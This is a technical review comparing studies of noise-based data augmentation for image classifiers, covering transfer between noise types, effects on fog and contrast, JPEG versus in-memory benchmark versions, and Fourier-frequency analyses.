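The strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has σ = 0.38, which corresponds to a width of 0.2, and three of the seven levels exceed that. For salt-and-pepper noise, Geirhos and colleagues replaced between 10% and 95% of the pixels, while the impulse noise in ImageNet-C replaces at most 27% of the values. Greyscale makes the task harder still because the noise is the same in all three colour channels, so a network cannot reduce it by averaging across them, as it can with the separate draws in ImageNet-C.

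Ordinary networks fail at the low end of this scale. Geirhos and colleagues tested the same uniform noise in 2017 and found that a width of 0.1 cut VGG-16's accuracy from 89.9% to 44.0%, while people's fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%. At a width of 0.35, all three networks in that study performed at chance.

The objection about severity is fair, but severity does not fully explain the result. The networks were trained on both weak and strong noise, and the main comparison used an intermediate test level at which specialists did well. Rusak and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with weaker uniform and salt-and-pepper noise. In their closest test, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 and again measured how much noise it took to make the network mislabel a picture. The median rose from a σ of about 0.10 to 0.19 for both Gaussian and uniform noise.

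The transfer is perfect, but the two noises were almost interchangeable to begin with. Each filter in the first layer of a ResNet-50 sums 147 pixel values. A sum of that many independent draws is close to Gaussian whether the draws are uniform or Gaussian, which probably explains why the two noises have the same effect. Salt-and-pepper noise is a harder test because it leaves some pixels untouched and destroys others.

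Apart from its effect on strength, the reduced contrast may matter because it makes salt-and-pepper noise easy to identify. Every corrupted pixel in this experiment is exactly 0 or 1, and every intact pixel is between 0.35 and 0.65, so a network could learn to recognise the corrupted pixels and discount them. This method would be useless against uniform noise of width 0.2, which changes every pixel and pushes none of them to 0 or 1. It would also be less reliable at full contrast, because photographs contain real black and white pixels. Geirhos and colleagues did not examine whether their networks learned this method, but it would help to explain how a network trained on one noise can excel on that noise and fail on the other.

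### Leaving out impulse noise on CIFAR-10-C

A similar all-but-one test gave nearly the opposite result. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used a Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network, and a version of CIFAR-10-C with 15 corruptions. For a given corruption and severity, they trained a network on the other corruptions at the same severity and tested it on the one left out. Software problems kept two corruptions out of the training data, so each network trained on twelve.

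The table shows their accuracy on three kinds of noise, averaged over the five severities. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image transformations, used here without any corruptions that appear in the benchmark. In the last row, each noise score comes from networks that were not trained on that noise, and the clean accuracy is averaged over every all-but-one network.

| Training | Impulse noise | Shot noise | Speckle noise | Clean images |
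|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.3% | 67.7% | 70.4% | 96.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 83.1% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| AutoAugment | 85.6% | 78.3% | 81.3% | 96.9% |
| All but the tested corruption | 90.2% | 93.4% | 93.5% | 95.5% |

Networks trained without impulse noise correctly labelled 90.2% of images with impulse noise, 36 points more than an ordinary network. This does not necessarily refute the claim that noise training fails on unfamiliar noise, because the networks were trained on shot noise and speckle noise, which are also independent from pixel to pixel.

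Training on Gaussian noise alone raised accuracy on impulse noise by 29 points. It worked even better on shot and speckle noise, where accuracy was within two points of the all-but-one networks'. This makes sense because shot and speckle noise resemble Gaussian noise whose strength varies with brightness. After Gaussian training, the error rate was 16.9% on impulse noise and 7.7% on shot noise.

The AutoAugment result weakens the case for transfer from one noise to another. That network trained without any random pixel noise, yet it reached 85.6% on impulse noise, more than the network trained on Gaussian noise. The impulse noise in CIFAR-10-C is evidently mild enough that unrelated training can remove most of the damage. In the all-but-one training, shot and speckle noise may therefore have added only a few points to what the other ten corruptions would have achieved. Yin and colleagues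 did not train a network on those ten alone, so how much the two noises added is unknown.

Results for the other corruptions suggest that having similar corruptions in the training data does matter. When Gaussian blur was left out but defocus and zoom blur were included, accuracy on Gaussian blur still rose from 72.7% to 94.5%. When fog was left out, accuracy on it rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, and when brightness changes were left out, accuracy on them fell from 94.9% to 94.1%. Fog and brightness had less room for improvement, but training on a dozen other corruptions removed few of the fog errors and none of the brightness errors.

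### Why the two experiments disagree

The two all-but-one tests differ in nearly every respect that could affect the outcome.

| | Geirhos and colleagues (2018) | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet photographs in 16 classes, with noise added in greyscale at 30% contrast | CIFAR-10 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels at full contrast |
| Noise left out | Uniform or salt-and-pepper | Impulse, shot or speckle |
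| Other pixel noise in training | One kind, on about an eighth of the images | Two kinds, among twelve corruptions |
| Strength in training | Random, from none to extreme | The same severity as in the test |
| Ordinary network on the left-out noise | Near chance | 54.3% on impulse noise |
| All-but-one network on the left-out noise | 11 to 14% | 90.2% on impulse noise |

The smaller images are probably not the main reason. Yin and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with Gaussian noise of σ up to 0.4 and tested it on full-size photographs with the stronger noise of ImageNet-C. Its accuracy on impulse noise rose from 42.1% to 67.9%, close to its 69.6% on Gaussian noise. Gaussian and uniform noise are practically equivalent for a ResNet-50, so this result nearly contradicts the finding that the uniform-noise specialist fails on salt-and-pepper noise.

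The remaining differences are the strength of the noise, the reduced contrast, the greyscale images and the amount of training data. Strength is the most likely explanation. Mild noise leaves most of the picture intact, so a network only needs to become somewhat less sensitive to fine detail, which helps against any mild noise. When most of the pixels are wrong, the network has to identify the object from the little information that remains, and the best way to do this depends on the type of noise. For example, averaging neighbouring pixels works well against uniform noise but poorly when each pixel is either intact or carries no information.

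This explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would repeat the 16-class experiment at full contrast, with uniform noise of σ between 0.08 and 0.38 and salt-and-pepper noise on 3% to 27% of the pixels, and then change contrast, strength and colour one at a time. Yin and colleagues also matched the severity in training and testing, whereas severity will vary for a camera in use. Matching favours transfer because a network can do best near the noise strength it trained on.

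### Heavy-tailed training noise

If Gaussian noise transfers only partly to impulse noise, a training noise with more extreme values might transfer better. Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023), in *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, tested this with alpha-stable distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian. The density has no simple formula in general, so the usual definition is through its characteristic function (the average of $e^{itX}$ for a random draw $X$):

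$$\phi(t)=\exp\big(it\delta-\gamma|t|^{\alpha}\big),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 2$$

Here δ is the centre, γ controls the spread, and the exponent α determines how often extreme values occur. The distribution is Gaussian at α = 2 and Cauchy at α = 1. For every α below 2, the variance is infinite, so the standard deviation σ is not finite.

If half of all draws from each of a Gaussian and a Cauchy distribution fall between −0.05 and 0.05, fewer than one in a thousand Gaussian draws lie beyond ±0.25, compared with about one in eight Cauchy draws. Clipping turns the most extreme values into pure black or white, so an image with Cauchy noise looks like a mixture of mild grain and salt-and-pepper noise.

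For each value of α, Yuan and colleagues trained a small residual network, ResNet20, on the clean CIFAR-10 training set plus ten noisy copies of it. They tried several values of γ for each α and kept the best. They trained another network on a "multiple noise" set, in which different images had noise with different values of α, from 0.9 to 2. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10-C.

| Training noise | Impulse noise | Glass blur | Defocus blur | All corruptions |
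|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 33.4% | 66.9% | 60.5% |
| Gaussian | 63.0% | 58.3% | 64.7% | 65.3% |
| Multiple | 74.2% | 65.5% | 70.3% | 68.5% |
| Cauchy | 75.6% | 66.6% | 69.4% | 68.9% |

On impulse noise, the Cauchy network was 12.6 points more accurate than the Gaussian one. It was not trained on the benchmark's impulse noise, but clipped Cauchy noise also turns many pixels black or white, so most of this gain is what one would expect from training on a similar corruption. Cauchy training also improved accuracy on defocus blur, which is more surprising because defocus blur adds no extreme pixel values and Gaussian training slightly reduced accuracy on it.

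Yuan and colleagues found that networks trained on heavy-tailed noise did at least as well on test images with Gaussian noise as networks trained on Gaussian noise. Gaussian training also helped on heavy-tailed test noise, but clearly less than heavy-tailed training did. A likely reason is that heavy-tailed noise contains many small changes as well as a few large ones, while Gaussian noise of moderate strength contains almost no extreme changes. Someone who does not know which noise to expect would therefore do better to train on heavy-tailed noise, at least on these small images.

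These networks were weak, however. The Gaussian-trained ResNet20 scored 63.0% on impulse noise, compared with 83.1% for the Gaussian-trained network of Yin and colleagues, which was much larger and saw fresh noise in every batch. The advantage of Cauchy noise might shrink in a stronger network, which has less room to improve. On MNIST-C the Cauchy network averaged 46.3% and the Gaussian one 45.6%, but both had only three units per layer, so this comparison is weak evidence about practical classifiers.

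### A transfer matrix for noise inside the network

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested a grid of distortions but added noise to the network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, instead of to the images. They first trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing. They then passed clean and distorted versions of the training images through it and recorded how the distortion changed the activations. From these differences they calculated a covariance matrix, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together.

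Next they froze the early layers and retrained the later ones on clean pictures, adding Gaussian noise with this covariance to the activations. The later layers thus learned to tolerate changes in the directions the distortion had moved the activations, without receiving a distorted picture. This worked well when the covariance came from the same distortion as the one in the test. At the second-highest severity, accuracy rose from 59% to 82% on Gaussian noise, from 57% to 82% on impulse noise and from 30% to 64% on motion blur. Unstructured noise of the same total strength gave 62%, 69% and 29%.

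Preble and colleagues then tested each network on the distortions it had not been trained on, at maximum severity. Most combinations gave little or no benefit over a network trained without added noise. The benefits of training on motion blur, rotation or covered-up image areas were especially specific to that distortion. The main exceptions were distortions that add noise or change brightness. Gaussian and impulse noise matched best, and a network trained on one handled the other almost as well.

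This agrees with the results on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, but the method favours transfer between those two noises. Both act independently on each pixel, so they should move the activations in similar directions. They differ mainly in strength and in how often they produce extreme values. Preble and colleagues removed the difference in strength by rescaling every covariance matrix to the same total variance, and the difference in extreme values by always drawing the added noise from a Gaussian distribution. A network trained directly on noisy pictures is exposed to both differences and could become more specialised.

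They also applied the method to a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and learns how to combine information between them. That experiment used CIFAR-10 and covered only adversarial attacks, so it did not test whether a transformer trained on one kind of pixel noise can handle another.

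## Results of Gaussian and speckle noise training by corruption type

The benefit of noise training on corruptions other than noise depends heavily on the corruption type. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned one ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 and another on speckle noise, then tested both on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The Gaussian runs took 30 to 90 epochs to converge, while the speckle run took 10.

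The group averages in the table and the speckle model's non-noise accuracy are calculated from rounded scores for single corruptions. Rusak, Schott and colleagues published the speckle model's clean accuracy with their code. The last column lists the corruptions in each group for which Gaussian training changed accuracy most and least favourably, with the changes in percentage points.

| Test images | Ordinary | Speckle | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | Best and worst change, Gaussian |
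|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 corruptions) | 27% | 54% | 58% | impulse +33, Gaussian +29 |
| Blur (4) | 35% | 38% | 43% | glass +11, motion +4 |
| Weather (4) | 46% | 47% | 48% | frost +6, fog −2 |
| Digital (4) | 46% | 49% | 52% | pixelation +10, contrast 0 |
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2% | 46.4% | 49.4% | |
| Non-noise accuracy | 42.3% | 44.6% | 47.1% | |
| Clean images | 76.1% | 75.8% | 75.9% | |

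Four corruptions account for almost two thirds of the Gaussian model's gain outside the noise group. Accuracy rose from 27% to 38% on glass blur, from 45% to 55% on pixelation, from 53% to 62% on JPEG compression and from 39% to 47% on defocus blur. All four remove or scramble fine detail but leave large shapes in place. Accuracy stayed at 68% on brightness changes and at 39% on reduced contrast, and fell from 46% to 44% on fog. The small gain on weather corruptions comes mainly from frost.

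The speckle model scored 58% on shot noise, which speckle resembles, compared with 59% for the Gaussian model. On impulse noise, it scored 49%, compared with 57% for the Gaussian model. Outside the noise group, its gain was about half that of the Gaussian model. The type of noise may not explain these differences, since the two models also differed in noise strength and length of training.

Models with similar overall scores can perform differently by corruption type. Rusak and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 with σ drawn from the benchmark's five levels, 0.08 to 0.38. Its corruption accuracy was 49.2%, nearly the same as the 49.4% of the σ = 0.5 model, but it was about 7 points better on the noise group and 2 points worse on the other corruptions.

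### Good or poor generalisation

Rusak and colleagues conclude that noise training "generalizes surprisingly well" to unfamiliar corruptions. The results support this conclusion: accuracy on the 12 non-noise corruptions rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The earlier experiments had given little reason to expect any benefit on these corruptions.

Most of the gain in corruption accuracy came from the three noise corruptions, which make up a fifth of the benchmark. They contributed 6.3 of the 10.2 points gained with Gaussian training and about three quarters of the gain with speckle training. Compared with the ordinary network, the Gaussian model made 43% fewer errors on noise but only 8% fewer on the other corruptions, and it still mislabelled more than half of the images with those other corruptions.

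*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports less favourable results. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on one or a few corruptions at a time, with random severities. They found some transfer to other corruptions, but each network was generally robust only to the corruptions it was trained on.

The gain outside the noise group is substantial, but small compared with the gain on noise. If a particular corruption is expected, training on it directly is much more effective. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), accuracy on strongly blurred images rose from about 20% to over 80% when only 10 to 20% of the training images were blurry. That classification task is different and apparently easier, so these numbers are not directly comparable with the 7-point gain on blur in ImageNet-C.

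### Losses on fog and contrast

Two studies from 2019 found clear drops in accuracy on fog and contrast, whereas Rusak and colleagues found almost no change on these corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, adding Gaussian noise to every image, with σ drawn between 0 and 0.1. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10-C. The last column divides the noise-trained network's error rate by the ordinary network's, so a value above 1 means noise training increased errors.

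| Corruption | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 0.24 |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 0.38 |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 0.45 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 0.46 |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 1.19 |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 1.49 |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 2.42 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 2.80 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3% | 82.9% | 0.98 |

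Accuracy fell on six of the 15 corruptions, but by more than 4 points only on fog and contrast. Average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points, almost entirely because of gains on the three noise corruptions in this version of the benchmark (impulse, shot and speckle). Over the other 12, the average gain was 0.8 points, since the improvements on glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression were only slightly larger than the losses on fog and contrast.

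The mCE fell only from 100 to 98. Yin and colleagues use the ordinary network as the baseline instead of AlexNet, so their mCE is the average of the error ratios. A ratio can fall by at most 1 but has no limit on how far it can rise, and the increase of 1.80 on fog is more than twice the size of the decrease on shot noise. Without fog and contrast, the mCE would be about 73.

Ford and colleagues measured accuracy at each severity and found that the losses grow quickly as the corruption gets stronger. They also trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 with σ up to 0.1. On the mildest reduction in contrast, it scored 90.5%, compared with 94.7% for an ordinary network. On the strongest, it scored 19.4% (guessing would give 10%), compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. On the strongest fog, it scored 38.0%, compared with 76.6%. When they raised the maximum σ to 0.4, average accuracy over the whole benchmark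 fell to 74.7%, below the ordinary network's 76.3%.

The size of the drop in the contrast score also depends on the baseline. The noise-trained networks in the two studies scored almost the same on contrast, 58.9% and 57.0%, but the ordinary networks scored 92.2% and 82.3%, so the average drop was 33 points in one study and 25 in the other. Noise training lowered the score in both studies, probably because fog and low contrast change large areas of a picture together and noise-trained networks rely more on such coarse information.

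Noise training does not always reduce accuracy on fog. In Rusak and colleagues' experiments on the handwritten digits of MNIST-C, Gaussian training with σ = 0.5 raised accuracy on fog from 50% to 91%, and on brightness changes from 88% to 98%. After clipping, noise of this strength brightens the digits' black background by about 0.2 on average, so the training images contained something like a grey haze. This probably explains part of the improvement, although Rusak and colleagues did not test it.

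### The same corruptions in memory and in JPEG files

Researchers can test a network on ImageNet-C by downloading the corrupted pictures as JPEG files, or by running the benchmark's code on clean pictures and passing the results directly to the network. Ford and colleagues did both with an InceptionV3 that they had trained on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.4. On the strongest Gaussian noise, it was 57% accurate when they applied the noise in memory and 10% accurate on the released files. In one example, the network labelled the uncompressed noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed one "submarine", although the two look almost identical to a person.

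This was an extreme case, but the effect is also large on average. Across the five severities of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network scored 67.5% on images corrupted in memory and 40.3% on the JPEG files. An ordinary InceptionV3 dropped only from 40.3% to 36.6%. Noise training gave an advantage of 27 points on uncompressed noise but less than 4 points on compressed noise.

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the fine patterns in each block. It usually also stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. After compression, the noise in neighbouring pixels is no longer independent. Noise training adds the noise after decoding the picture, so the training images contained only independent noise. The network had evidently adapted to the exact statistics of that noise. If it had only become less sensitive to fine grain, light compression should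 have made little difference, because the noise still looks much the same.

When Ford and colleagues applied the benchmark's JPEG corruption alone, in memory, the noise-trained network scored 63.6% and the ordinary one 56.2%. Noise training therefore helped with heavy compression and with strong noise separately, but much less with noise that was then lightly compressed.

Noise training does not have to produce such a narrow fit. Rusak and colleagues also fine-tuned an InceptionV3, using noise with σ = 0.4 and leaving half of each batch clean. Their network averaged 59.9% on the three noise corruptions in the JPEG files, compared with 38.9% for Ford and colleagues' network. Both groups used the same architecture and test, so the difference must come from how they trained their networks.

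The next table compares the effect of noise training in five tests on ImageNet-C, in percentage points relative to each study's ordinary network. The non-noise column covers only the nine corruptions that all five tests include, because software problems prevented Ford et al. and Yin et al. from applying motion blur, snow and frost in memory. The results for Rusak et al. are from networks trained with σ = 0.5.

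| Network | Test images | Noise group | Nine non-noise corruptions | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Rusak and colleagues | JPEG files | +31.3 | +5.2 | −2 | 0 |
| InceptionV3, Rusak and colleagues | JPEG files | +20.8 | +5.4 | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| InceptionV3, Ford and colleagues | JPEG files | +3.7 | +3.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| InceptionV3, Ford and colleagues | In memory | +28.1 | +3.0 | −6.0 | −6.2 |
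| ResNet-50, Yin and colleagues | In memory | +25.2 | +0.3 | −9.8 | −8.7 |

The clear losses on fog and contrast appear only in the in-memory tests. Ford and colleagues tested the same two networks in memory and on JPEG files, so the change in their results comes from the test images alone. Compression lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on fog from 60.0% to 52.4%, but the noise-trained network's only from 54.0% to 52.3%. The noise-trained network's greater tolerance of compression offset its weakness on fog in the JPEG tests.

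On the JPEG files, noise training improved accuracy by 1.6 points on the mildest fog and reduced it by 2.5 points on the strongest, but the average doesn't show this difference. On uncompressed fog images held in memory, noise training reduced accuracy at every severity, by 2.1 points on the mildest fog and 11.4 on the strongest. Rusak and colleagues report results only for the JPEG files, following the benchmark's advice on reproducibility. Their networks might therefore also lose accuracy on uncompressed fog.

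File format does not explain all the disagreement between the studies. On the JPEG files, Rusak and colleagues' InceptionV3 gained more than Ford and colleagues' on both noise and the nine other corruptions. It also gained 0.7 points on clean images. This suggests the additional training helped in general, which may account for some of the improvement on fog and contrast.

Absolute scores from the in-memory and JPEG versions of the benchmark are not comparable. On Gaussian noise, Yin and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 scored 44.9% on the in-memory version, while Rusak and colleagues' scored 29.3% on the JPEG version, although both were about 76% accurate on clean images. Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50 scored 58%, 29 points above their ordinary one. Comparing it with Yin and colleagues' ordinary model instead would make the benefit of noise training look like only 13 points.

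Published averages can also cover different corruptions. Ford and colleagues report that their noise-trained network averages 52.6% over 11 corruptions in memory and 42.7% over 14 corruptions on the JPEG files. On the 11 shared corruptions, noise training gained 7.6 points in memory and 3.9 on the files.

Some later comparisons of many models score the two versions separately. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* does so because of Ford and colleagues' finding, and *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) reports significant discrepancies between the versions for some models. CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem because its creators released the images as uncompressed arrays, so compression artifacts did not cause the large losses on its fog and contrast corruptions.

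### Vision transformers in 2026

The networks above are all convolutional, meaning that they apply small filters across the whole picture, and most of the results date from 2020 or earlier. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) gives vision transformer results for every corruption in ImageNet-C. Wiemann et al. fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer. They alternated five epochs of clean images with one epoch of only noisy images, rather than mixing the two in each batch, and took smaller training steps in the noisy epochs.

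Training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions compared with the same network fine-tuned on clean images. The average gain was 5.0 points on noise, 2.6 on blur, 3.1 on weather and 2.9 on digital corruptions. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points on fog and 2.5 on contrast. The gains were much more even across corruptions than those of Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50, but much smaller on noise.

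Part of this uniform improvement may reflect a better classifier, because clean accuracy also rose from 79.9% to 80.5%. Wiemann and colleagues repeated the experiment with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. This gave a stronger baseline, with 82.5% clean accuracy. Adding Gaussian noise then raised accuracy by 2.4 points on the noise group but only 0.3 on the other corruptions, and fog and contrast hardly changed. The benefit beyond noise corruptions therefore depends on how well the rest of the training already works.

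In the same study, training with Gaussian noise also improved a ResNet-50 on every corruption, but only by about 1 point. Impulse noise helped somewhat more, by an average of 1.5 points on the noise group and 1.9 on the rest. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that impulse noise prevents convolutional networks from relying too much on individual pixels, while Gaussian noise helps transformers use finer local detail. The accuracy results fit this explanation, but comparing only two architectures on ImageNet cannot establish the cause.

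The study's baseline was also unusually weak. Its ordinary ResNet-50 was 74.2% accurate on clean images but only 10.9% accurate on ImageNet-C, whereas Rusak and colleagues measured 39.2% on ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50 and 21.1% even for AlexNet. This gap suggests that the fine-tuning or the processing of the test images differed in some important way. The changes in accuracy within the study are still informative, but its absolute scores should not be compared with those of other studies.

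Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found narrower gains in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. They fine-tuned copies of a ViT-B/16 on 10,000 ImageNet images with either Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur, for up to ten epochs. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, and training on noise likewise improved accuracy on noisy images. Each kind of training had little or no effect on accuracy for the other corruption, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

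The two transformer studies disagree less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues tested on only 1,000 images, too few to reliably detect a gain like the 2.6 points Wiemann and colleagues measured on blur. Their training set was also less than a hundredth the size of ImageNet's, which leaves less room for general improvement. Their results still make a large benefit on blur unlikely for this kind of short fine-tuning, but they did not test fog or contrast.

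## Frequency tests of what noise-trained networks rely on

Gaussian noise training helps most against corruptions that affect fine detail, and in several experiments it reduced accuracy on fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues proposed that both effects occur because noise training makes a network rely less on fine patterns and more on coarse ones. They tested this by splitting images and corruptions into spatial frequencies.

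### Spatial frequency and white noise

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of regular wave patterns, each with its own direction and strength. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles it completes across the image. Smooth shading and large shapes consist mainly of low frequencies, while hair, grass and sharp edges need high ones. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so it can hold at most 16 cycles in each direction.

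In photographs, the strength of a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so a pattern with 16 cycles across the image is typically about a sixteenth as strong as one with a single cycle. Independent pixel noise, called white noise, has the same average strength at every frequency. Relative to the photograph, it is therefore about 16 times stronger at 16 cycles than at one, and in this sense it is a high-frequency corruption. Fine patterns also greatly outnumber coarse ones. Only 9 of the 1,024 frequency components of a CIFAR-10 image have at most one cycle in each direction, so they carry less than 1% of the energy of white noise.

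To classify the other corruptions, Yin and colleagues subtracted each original image from its corrupted version and averaged the spectrum of the difference. Many kinds of blur count as high-frequency because the difference is largely lost detail. Fog and contrast changes have most of their energy at low frequencies. Lowering the contrast weakens every pattern by the same factor, so the spectrum of the difference resembles the original image's, which is also mostly low-frequency.

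### Fourier heat maps

A Fourier heat map shows how often a network fails when a single wave pattern disturbs its input. Yin and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. Choose one frequency and construct the matching wave pattern $U_{i,j}$, scaled to length 1.
2. Add the pattern to each test image $X$, giving $X+rvU_{i,j}$. The strength $v$ is fixed, and $r$ is randomly +1 or −1 for each colour channel.
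3. Classify the altered images and record the error rate.
4. Repeat this for the other frequencies and plot the error rates as a grid, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

They used $v=4$ on CIFAR-10, which changes a typical pixel value by about 0.13, and $v=15.7$ on ImageNet, which changes it by about 0.07. The ordinary networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on Gaussian noise made far fewer errors at high frequencies and somewhat more at the lowest ones. Worst-case adversarial training had a similar effect on CIFAR-10.

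The improvement at high frequencies holds even for patterns much stronger than those in the training noise. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues trained with σ up to 0.1, which gives any single pattern a typical strength of at most 0.1. The heat map tests patterns 40 times as strong. A network that had adapted only to the exact training noise would be unlikely to tolerate them, so the result suggests that the network had become less responsive to fine patterns in general.

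However, the maps are easy to misread because the added pattern has a fixed strength. Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* that the pattern is small compared with the picture's own content at low frequencies and large at high ones. This difference may partly explain an ordinary network's tolerance of low frequencies. Comparing two networks at the same frequency avoids this problem. Researchers still use the maps for such comparisons, for instance in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), which tests networks with some of their connections removed.

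Yin and colleagues also tested noise that contained many patterns at once. They drew Gaussian noise, kept only a band of low or high frequencies, and rescaled the result to a length of 8. When the noise contained only the nine lowest-frequency components, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained network. With high-frequency noise of the same length, the noise-trained network did much better than the ordinary one.

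### High-frequency energy and accuracy

The next test compared the frequency content of real corruptions with the change in accuracy. For each corruption $C$ in CIFAR-10-C, Yin and colleagues calculated the share of its energy at high frequencies:

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

Here $H$ is a filter that keeps only patterns with at least three cycles both horizontally and vertically. White noise has a share of about 71% before clipping. Training on Gaussian noise tended to improve accuracy more on corruptions with higher shares and to reduce it on those with low shares.

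This trend is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the 15 corruptions resemble the training noise, so the network should improve on them regardless of their frequency. Some corruptions with similar frequencies also had very different results. Brightness and contrast changes are both low-frequency corruptions, but noise training reduced accuracy about ten times as much on contrast, possibly because the network had learned to ignore faint patterns and lowering the contrast makes the whole picture faint. Yin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

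### Filters placed before the network

If noise training works by making a network ignore fine patterns, removing those patterns with a filter should have a similar effect. Yin and colleagues trained networks behind a fixed low-pass filter, which lets only coarse patterns through. It kept patterns with up to 7 cycles in each direction on CIFAR-10 and up to 22 on ImageNet. They trained other networks behind a high-pass filter, which removes coarse patterns. This filter was very mild, removing only the overall brightness and patterns that vary only horizontally or only vertically.

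The table shows the change in accuracy relative to an ordinary network, in percentage points, with averages calculated from the published scores. The blur row covers five kinds of blur on CIFAR-10-C and three on ImageNet-C.

| Test images | CIFAR-10-C, low-pass | CIFAR-10-C, high-pass | ImageNet-C, low-pass | ImageNet-C, high-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 corruptions) | +5.7 | −15.5 | +5.1 | −4.8 |
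| Blur | +13.6 | −10.3 | +10.4 | −7.2 |
| Pixelation | +18.4 | −10.8 | +9.6 | −5.9 |
| Fog | −8.1 | −1.9 | −16.8 | +7.4 |
| Contrast | −13.1 | −4.2 | −9.8 | +4.6 |
| Clean images | −3.9 | −2.5 | −5.4 | −1.2 |

The low-pass filter produced the same pattern of gains and losses as noise training, even though none of the training images contained added noise. This is good evidence that relying on coarse patterns is enough to cause losses on fog and contrast. The blur result is less surprising, because low-pass filtering is a form of blurring.

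Noise training must do more than suppress fine detail, because Gaussian training raised accuracy on the noise corruptions by about 25 points on both benchmarks, roughly five times as much as the filter did. On CIFAR-10 the filter removes 78% of the energy of white noise. The rest lies at frequencies the network uses, and nothing in training on clean pictures alone teaches a network to tolerate it.

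*Frequency Regularization* (2025) reports a similar limitation for L2 regularisation, the usual penalty on large weights. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty slowed the growth of high-frequency energy by a factor of about three. The regularised networks did better than unregularised ones on low-resolution pictures but were brittle under Gaussian noise. According to the study, they were brittle because the noise also disturbs the low-frequency structures they depend on.

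Yin and colleagues' high-pass filter improved accuracy on ImageNet-C's fog and contrast corruptions, although it removed less than 1% of the frequency components. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in images where texture matters more than shape, such as tissue samples and textiles. On these images, ordinary networks relied heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies, and even mild fog reduced their accuracy by as much as 70%. Removing those frequencies from the training and test images improved accuracy under fog by up to 40%. CIFAR-10 was an exception, and networks used a more balanced range of frequencies there. Yin and colleagues' filter did not help with fog on CIFAR-10-C either. Şirin and colleagues did not use noise training, but their results support the link between reliance on coarse patterns and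 failure in fog.

### Where the network suppresses fine detail

A network can tolerate high-frequency noise either by discarding fine detail or by using the detail while averaging out the noise. Heat maps of the final error rate do not distinguish between the two.

Gontijo Lopes and colleagues found that in networks trained on strong Gaussian noise, with σ up to 1.0, the first layer responded little to high frequencies and lacked the fine-grained filters of ordinary networks. These networks also failed on pictures that contained only high frequencies, while ordinary networks could still classify many of them. Noise training had caused the networks to discard useful information, which would help explain their lower accuracy on clean images. Adding the noise only in patches avoided much of this loss.

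Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, took VGG-19, a 19-layer network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on clean and noisy pictures. They found almost no change in the first layer, and the ordinary and noise-trained networks did not differ clearly until the fourth. From that layer on, the effect of white noise shrank from layer to layer in the noise-trained network, probably because later layers combine information from larger areas, where independent noise partly cancels out.

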